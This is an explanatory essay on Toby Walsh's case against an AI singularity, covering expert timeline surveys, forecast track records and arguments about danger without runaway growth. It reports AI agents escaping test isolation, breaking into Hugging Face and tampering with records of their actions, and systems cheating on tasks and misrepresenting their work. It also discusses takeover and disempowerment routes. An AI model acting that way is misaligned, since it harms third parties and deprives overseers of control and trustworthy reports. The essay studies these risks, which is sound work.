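| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43) | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (72) | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association (26) | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors (29) | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
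| All (170) | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey were leading AI researchers, while 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. People working on general intelligence might be inclined to expect it soon, and they were also the keenest to reply. Sceptics may have declined to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, which gave no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates but were too few to settle the matter.

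The objection explains part of the gap between the two surveys. In the other three groups, the median for a 50% chance was 2048 or 2050, so the enthusiasts made the overall date about a decade earlier. Walsh's experts gave dates 11 to 15 years later still, although he had thought recent successes in deep learning might lead to earlier predictions.

It explains almost none of the gap at 90%, where the most cited authors gave 2070 and Walsh's experts gave 2109 and 2118. Some of this gap may exist because Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians. For a 90% chance, 28 of the 170 respondents had ticked "never", and counting them as later than any date would have made the median later.

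Walsh recounts that in March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when we would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under the title "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

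The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November. Etzioni had described anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell answered that a person can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still worry about it. Russell, who had warned about the risks for years, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll. He and Dafoe added that Bostrom's case for concern did not depend on superintelligence being close.

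Their reply is convincing, because Etzioni asked only about timing and his title is about danger. His results also don't conflict much with Müller and Bostrom's. In 2016 the year 2050 was 34 years away, so someone who agreed with the most cited authors would probably have chosen "more than 25 years". Walsh, who expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, probably would have too. Walsh thought it very difficult to draw conclusions from so few answer options, so he went back to Müller and Bostrom's question.

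### What researchers think about an intelligence explosion

Walsh's survey cannot test his argument against the singularity. He asked when machines would reach high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but a singularity depends on how fast they improve after that. A researcher could expect HLMI in 2061 and an intelligence explosion a year later, or HLMI in 2030 and slow progress for the rest of the century. Walsh repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about dates but not their next one, about the years after HLMI, which was much closer to his argument.

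The answers to that question would have given him some support. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance that machines would be far beyond humans within two years of HLMI, and the most cited authors gave 5%. The forecasts for 30 years are weaker evidence either way, since steady work by people could also take machines that far. The enthusiasts were much more confident than the rest about the 30-year forecast, with a median of 90% against 50% for the most cited authors. Walsh's complaint about the sample therefore matters more for estimates of how fast machines would improve after HLMI than for estimates of when HLMI would arrive.

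*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier et al., 2017) reports a larger survey that asked directly about the intelligence explosion. Dafoe helped design the survey. In May and June 2016, a few months after Walsh's paper, the team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% replied.

Some respondents read a short version of Good's argument. In this version, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, repeated the question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, 299 of whom answered it. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* breaks down their answers.

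| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely or quite unlikely (0–40%) | 50% | 47% |

In both years, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, and about half thought it was unlikely or quite unlikely to be. According to AI Impacts, a 2022 survey gave a similar result, with 54% rating the chance as about even or better.

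Respondents were more doubtful about a very fast change. In all three surveys, the median chance of explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20%, and the median chance that AI would be vastly better than humans by then was 10%. Within 30 years, the first figure rose to 80% and the second to between 50% and 60%. These answers do not necessarily contradict the roughly even odds for the argument. The argument is only that feedback "could" have this effect, and it allows five years instead of two. The two sets of questions also went to different respondents.

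The results fit Walsh's cautious claim that a singularity is not inevitable, which very few respondents would have disputed. They only partly support his stronger claim that it is improbable. The argument is also about the speed of technology in general, whereas Walsh defines the singularity in terms of a machine's intelligence.

Between 2022 and 2023, the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, but the median answers about an intelligence explosion all stayed at the same figure or within the same band. Researchers evidently treated the two questions as separate. The stability doesn't show that their views on an explosion were well founded, because in 2023 they had almost no data on AI systems doing AI research.

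Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees largely agreed that AI systems would gradually turn from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

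A sample of 25 is too small to measure opinion in the field, but the split between academics and company researchers affects how to read the larger surveys. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia. Company researchers see the newest systems first, which may make their forecasts better informed, but they also have more reason to believe that their work will change the world.

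### How the wording changes the dates

Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition of HLMI than Walsh, requiring that machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation to the same standard. The two groups' predicted dates were many decades apart, although they should be close because an occupation consists of tasks.

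| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the respondents who considered occupations gave later dates. These respondents first estimated when machines could do particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through examples may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured society adopting the machines, although the question was only about what would be feasible.

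One of those jobs was AI researcher, the job on which an intelligence explosion depends. In 2016, respondents educated in Europe expected its automation to take 80 years, those educated in Asia 109, and those educated in North America about 124. The combined forecast for a machine that did every task better than people was only 45 years, although such a machine would also be better at AI research. Respondents educated in Asia expected all occupations to be automated in 104 years, five years before AI research, which is impossible because AI research is one of those occupations.

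The form of the question also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening. The other half estimated its probability after fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, answers given by the first method put HLMI 17 years away, while those given by the second put it 34 years away. Walsh used the first method, so the second might have given him even later dates.

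The choice of average can have just as large an effect. Müller and Bostrom's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, but the mean of the same answers was 2081, because a few people gave dates centuries away. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps require judgement.

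A 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues supports Walsh's results less than it appears to. They compared his medians of 2061 and 2065 with their own figure of 2057, called the two surveys' questions almost identical, and concluded that expert opinion was consistent across fields. But they say in their supplementary material that the definition Walsh borrowed is less demanding than theirs and should lead to earlier dates, whereas his dates were later.

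In a more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its regular panel of AI experts, what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of "rapid" AI progress best matched reality. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after criticism, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*. These are different claims, because a panelist could be certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the scenario and still think it had no chance of being the best match.

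### How the forecasts have fared

It is too early to check a forecast for 2061, but Grace and colleagues also asked in 2016 about narrower milestones, and the predicted dates for some of these have now arrived or passed.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | About 2022 | Not reached by then: a record-setting robot that year folded 30 to 40 garments an hour |
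| Write simple sorting programs in Python | About 2024 | Reached by 2021 |
| Write a history essay that would get a high grade at school | About 2026 | Reached by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for American and Canadian students | About 2050 | Reached in 2025 |

The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and too pessimistic about the rest, above all about mathematics. The typical respondent in 2023 expected AI to take another 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are very hard questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026,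 though formal validation could take several years. Experts were still deeply divided in 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the LEAP experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%.

Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts of AI progress by several groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and only the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

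Such a tally can exaggerate how pessimistic forecasters were. By 2026, a forecast of 2054 can be proved wrong only if it was too late, because a forecast that is too early can't be proved wrong until its date has passed. Shorter-term forecasts avoid most of this problem, and some have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions of benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median for a test of computer use was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. On a cybersecurity test, forecasts were 20 points too low. Even these short-term forecasts were therefore either about right or too cautious. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

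Later forecasts weaken Walsh's advice that the public should expect slower progress. In his survey, the readers expected high-level machine intelligence 22 years before the AI experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the opposite order in spring 2026 forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. This question is narrower than Walsh's, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap he found may have had more to do with which readers clicked on his link than with public opinion.

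Even the 2026 panel's forecasts lagged behind AI progress. All three groups expected AI to manage tasks lasting three to four hours by the end of the year, but Todd says it had reached three hours in April, the month the survey opened.

Forecasters can underestimate progress even without a runaway. Todd gives two main reasons for making early forecasts that were too slow. First, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so the forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd overlooked that on some benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes would make steady exponential progress look surprising. However, Todd also admits to giving too little weight to further acceleration.

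One group of forecasters now expects that acceleration to become an intelligence explosion very soon. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, even the forecaster who expected this soonest had put the 50% mark at the end of 2028. The group changed its forecast mainly because METR estimated, with wide error bars, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In 2016, the typical machine-learning researcher had expected AI research to be automated around the end of this century or later.

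## Whether AI can be dangerous without runaway growth

Walsh expected superhuman AI even without a singularity. If people had to program much of it painfully themselves, he wrote in 2016, AI might affect the economy and society less than both optimists and pessimists predicted. He still wanted people to start planning at once, because AI would probably change work a great deal in any case, and "even quite limited AI" would change war.

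The danger Walsh describes in war does not require a superhuman machine. In 2015 he helped organise an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and he has since argued that most present dangers need only "stupid AI". A drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer is dangerous because people armed it even though it does its job badly, and more intelligence might make it safer.

The forecast of less dramatic effects depends mainly on speed. A superhuman machine would have the same abilities whether people built it over forty years or it appeared overnight. The slower route helps only if society uses those forty years to prepare.

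### Walsh's later views

Walsh now expects superhuman AI sooner than he once did. In Big Issue's *Will AI be the end of humanity?*, he says he might change the title of his book *2062* to "2042". He told the Sydney Writers' Festival in 2025 that AI would cause disruption on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, "but much quicker", according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Toby Walsh on the AI singularity*. This forecast is bolder than the one in his paper, but still far milder than Hawking's.

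In the Big Issue article, Walsh nevertheless tells readers not to worry too much about existential risk. He expects intelligence to bring wisdom and humility. He also argues that companies and governments already have greater-than-human intelligence, since no single person knows how to build an iPhone, and they have not ended human affairs. He thinks competition stops any one intelligence from dominating the rest. He worries more about the AI bubble bursting, lost jobs and deepfakes. In *Will artificial intelligence outsmart humankind?*, Walsh (2025) says that intelligent people overestimate the importance of intelligence and that the real risk is power.

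In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Walsh responded with an article, which appears on the Australian Human Rights Institute's website as *How would AI actually kill all humans?*. It ranks five scenarios roughly from least to most probable. The first is that a superintelligence would do something we cannot imagine. The second is Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips.

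Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises the next two scenarios, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war. Walsh doubts that a pandemic would kill everyone, because viruses that spread easily tend to be less lethal. On nuclear war, he cites the Stuxnet worm, which reached Iranian centrifuges on a USB drive, as evidence that isolating a network from the internet is not foolproof. He adds that false intelligence generated by AI could mislead military commanders.

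Walsh ranks scenarios as less likely the more superhuman ability they require. A system could give false intelligence to a general without being superhuman at anything.

Walsh's newest book, *God AI*, seems to take extinction more seriously than the Big Issue article does. A review by The Point (2026) says the book explains why people are "rightly concerned" about it, and the publisher's description on NetGalley (2026) calls both a threat to our species and a great boon "very real possibilities". Because a reviewer and a publisher wrote these words, they are weak evidence that Walsh has changed his mind. He could also consistently think that extinction is unlikely and that people are right to be concerned about it.

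### The reply to the six arguments

Everyone in this dispute can agree that weak AI may do harm. They disagree about whether Walsh's doubts about a singularity make superhuman AI less of a threat. Everitt and colleagues say that artificial general intelligence could cause substantial problems even without a singularity, for example through social manipulation, new types of warfare or shifts in power. Viktoriya Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute published an essay on such risks in November 2015, about three months before Walsh's talk.

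The reply has three steps:

1. AI could threaten humanity if it outdid people in decisive areas, such as strategy, persuasion or hacking, and pursued ends that people would reject.
2. None of Walsh's six arguments puts a ceiling on machine ability near the human level.
3. Therefore, none of them rules out a dangerous superhuman AI.

The first step concerns what a system can do, not how quickly it gained that ability. It does not cover every danger. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. When people use AI as a weapon, they supply the harmful goals, and the AI only has to be capable and obedient.

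The second step is well supported. Only three of the arguments (limits, computational complexity and diminishing returns) could imply a ceiling on machine intelligence, and none gives a reason to place it near human ability. Walsh expected machines to surpass human ability, and AI already outperforms people in parts of mathematics.

The conclusion follows, but it is weak, because a danger that nobody has ruled out may still be very unlikely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) makes a much stronger claim. The institute's research scientists think that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be "an unprecedented catastrophe". Getting from the three steps to that claim also requires showing that the AI would probably have the wrong goals, that it would have enough access to act on them, and that people would fail to correct it in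 time. Walsh's six arguments address none of these premises.

### Whether the goals would be wrong

Walsh's hope that intelligence will bring wisdom conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that essentially any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Everitt and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this definition, if a system's goal is to make paperclips, greater intelligence makes it better at making them but gives it no more reason to question that goal.

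Walsh uses "intelligence" more loosely, since he says the smartest person knows how little they know. Such humility would make a machine more careful about its facts and plans, but would not necessarily make it care about people.

The orthogonality thesis is only the claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, so it does not show how often they will. One reason to expect trouble is that people are bad at stating what they want. In *AI's 'King Midas' problem*, an extract from *God AI*, Walsh (2026) considers how a poorly thought-out instruction to an advanced AI could end in disaster. In the myth, Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and even his food did.

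Another reason is that very different goals require some of the same means. Everitt and colleagues list self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement among these means. Walsh's arguments apply only to self-improvement. A machine that could never make itself smarter might still do its task better with more money and computers, and could not do it at all if somebody switched it off.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, suggested to Everitt and colleagues that advanced AI need not be an agent with long-term plans, because a collection of specialised tools could also be superhuman. Bostrom and the writer Gwern worried that the incentives to build agents would be too strong to resist, and as they feared, the leading companies now sell agents.

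The failures observed so far are mostly modest. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. These failures show that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour, but not that any system has a lasting goal of its own that conflicts with human survival.

### Access and power

Walsh's best answer to the reply is that the paperclip scenario confuses intelligence with power. Turning the planet into paperclip factories would require planning permission, he says, and campaigners would go to court while environmental activists blocked the bulldozers. In the words of the Australian Human Rights Institute article, the world contains "a lot of friction" that stops even very intelligent people from imposing their will.

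The argument works for large projects that everyone can see. It is less convincing for activities that can be done without permission, such as breaking into computers. It is also less convincing when a system's owners want it to succeed, because a company that expected to profit from the factories would apply for the permits itself.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes Walsh's distinction more exact. Luuk represents a system's impact as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control (the set of actions the system can carry out), each ranging from 0 to 1. Without control, the total is zero however intelligent the system is. A system with maximum intelligence and knowledge but little control (I = K = 1, C = 0.1) scores 0.3, while a system with neither intelligence nor knowledge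 but more control (I = K = 0, C = 0.5) scores 0.5. The formula is only a sketch, and nobody has measured these quantities, but it captures both Walsh's worry about stupid AI and his lack of worry about superintelligence.

Luuk also simulated agents that make progress by testing ideas. Intelligence helps an agent choose ideas that work but does not shorten the tests. If r is the share of ideas that would work, an agent with intelligence β picks a working idea with probability β + (1 − β)r. When one idea in ten would work, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. As working ideas become rarer, this ratio rises toward a limit of nine.

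Slow tests and required approvals held back even the best agents. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. In a digital setting, adding steps that needed authorisation cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. That agent had wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval took up a larger share of its time.

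These results partly follow from the assumptions. Luuk's agents cannot invent a quicker test, and a clever agent in real life may also get around the approval. Luuk accepts that a capable system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure, and that these protections are weakest where everything happens on computers.

Some evidence suggests that it would be hard for AI to cause human extinction. In Scientific American, a scientist from RAND, an American research organisation, describes working with an engineer and a mathematician on whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. They found that it would not be easy, but they deliberately counted only extinction, not a global catastrophe or the collapse of society.

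Access also depends on how carefully developers restrict it. In the 2015 essay, which Mind Matters (2019) quotes, Krakovna predicted that isolating advanced AI from the internet would be hard because it would run on large computing clusters or in the cloud. Krakovna also expected containment to be so inconvenient that many researchers would be tempted to skip it.

### An intrusion in 2026

An incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is relevant to all three premises. According to Chan and colleagues, the company gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages and got onto the internet without authorisation. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, took private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

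None of this required self-improvement. The agents pursued an assigned task by means nobody had approved. They gained access their developers had meant to deny them, and they tried to make it harder to reconstruct what they had done. The incident also weakens Walsh's argument from competition, because these agents worked together instead of keeping one another in check.

The incident is weak evidence about superhuman AI, however, since human hackers have broken into companies for decades. It is also poor evidence that the agents would seek power when given other work, because OpenAI had asked them to do hacking exercises and what they did was close to that task. People also discovered and investigated the incident. A system much better than people at deception might leave less to discover, but an incident involving weaker systems cannot show how likely that is.

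### Routes to danger without a runaway

Human-level AI could be powerful simply because many copies could run at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, AI agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens counts as a day's work, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction.

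The calculation assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than present ones, and that OpenAI would stop serving customers. Even the lowest figure is far above the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. The copies would not have to become cleverer to affect the balance of power in business, politics or war. They could also share the same faults, so millions of them might make the same mistake at once.

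A second route is a gradual takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, and that the earlier system would already be transforming the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

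Christiano's scenario is "slow" only in comparison with a sudden leap. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, while at a more usual 3% it takes about 23 years. The scenario therefore includes an acceleration and could still resemble what Walsh calls a singularity. It matters for the reply because it doesn't involve one machine in a laboratory suddenly surpassing everybody. People would already depend on powerful AI before the most dangerous systems arrived, which would give them experience of its faults but also make it harder to give up.

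A third route, which needs no acceleration, is that people could hand over decisions one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they had little influence left. AI Impacts includes this possibility in its account of how AI systems could take control, noting that they might slowly gain social and economic power instead of carrying out a sudden plan.

Christiano described one way AI could be dangerous without runaway growth in *What failure looks like* (2019). It is easier to train a system to improve something measurable than to give people what they want. For instance, a system might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. As such systems took over more of the economy and government, the measures could keep improving while people lost the ability to tell what was happening or change it.

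*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives a reason existing institutions might not prevent this. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some influence over them. If AI did most of the work, institutions would have less need to serve people. This is a problem for Walsh's comparison of superintelligent AI with companies and governments, which have been tolerable partly because they depend on people.

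The handover of decisions to AI would be slow enough for people to notice and resist. Voters could protect jobs or insist that people make certain decisions. The danger depends on competition, since a company or country that kept people in charge might fall behind one that did not. Walsh relies on competition to restrain AI, but here it would push everyone to hand over more decisions.

### What a runaway would add

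An intelligence explosion would make several of these dangers worse, mostly by leaving less time to deal with them. Chan and colleagues think progress might reach ten times today's pace. If it did, twenty years of progress at today's pace would happen in the two years it might take to pass a law.

Faster progress would help some defences more than others. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attacks and repairs. In biology, it might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one person at a time.

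Chan and colleagues also expect automated research to weaken human oversight. Researchers who no longer did the work could lose the skill to find faults in it, and a system with bad goals might pass those goals to its successors by corrupting their training. Some of this could happen under steady growth too, since it depends on how much of the research people hand over to AI.

Their remaining concern is how power is distributed among people. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Slower growth would give rivals more time to catch up.

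Chan and colleagues attach several caveats. AI might become superhuman in fields such as mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more warning. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time, which is similar to Walsh's point about friction. AI could also accelerate safety research, and the spread of AI could help prevent any one group from becoming dominant.

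### Time to correct mistakes

Slower growth is an advantage if systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones. Developers can study an intrusion by today's agents and change how they train and confine the next ones. Governments can write rules after seeing what goes wrong, as they did with cars and aircraft.

This only works if the system can be corrected and its owners want to correct it. Everitt and colleagues treat the first condition, known as corrigibility, as an unsolved research problem. They point out that an AI might create other agents to help with its task, and that switching off the original would not necessarily stop them. Owners may also not want to correct a faulty system if it is very profitable.

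Thorstad is right that doubts about the singularity should lower our concern wherever the case for existential risk rests on it. Suppose somebody thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% with runaway growth and 5% without it, and considers runaway growth as likely as not. Their overall estimate is then 12.5%. If Walsh and Thorstad persuade them that runaway growth has only a 10% chance, the estimate drops to 6.5%. Lowering it below 5% would require an argument about goals, access or correction. Someone who fears the slow loss of human influence, and thinks it equally likely with or without runaway growth, would have no reason to change their estimate.
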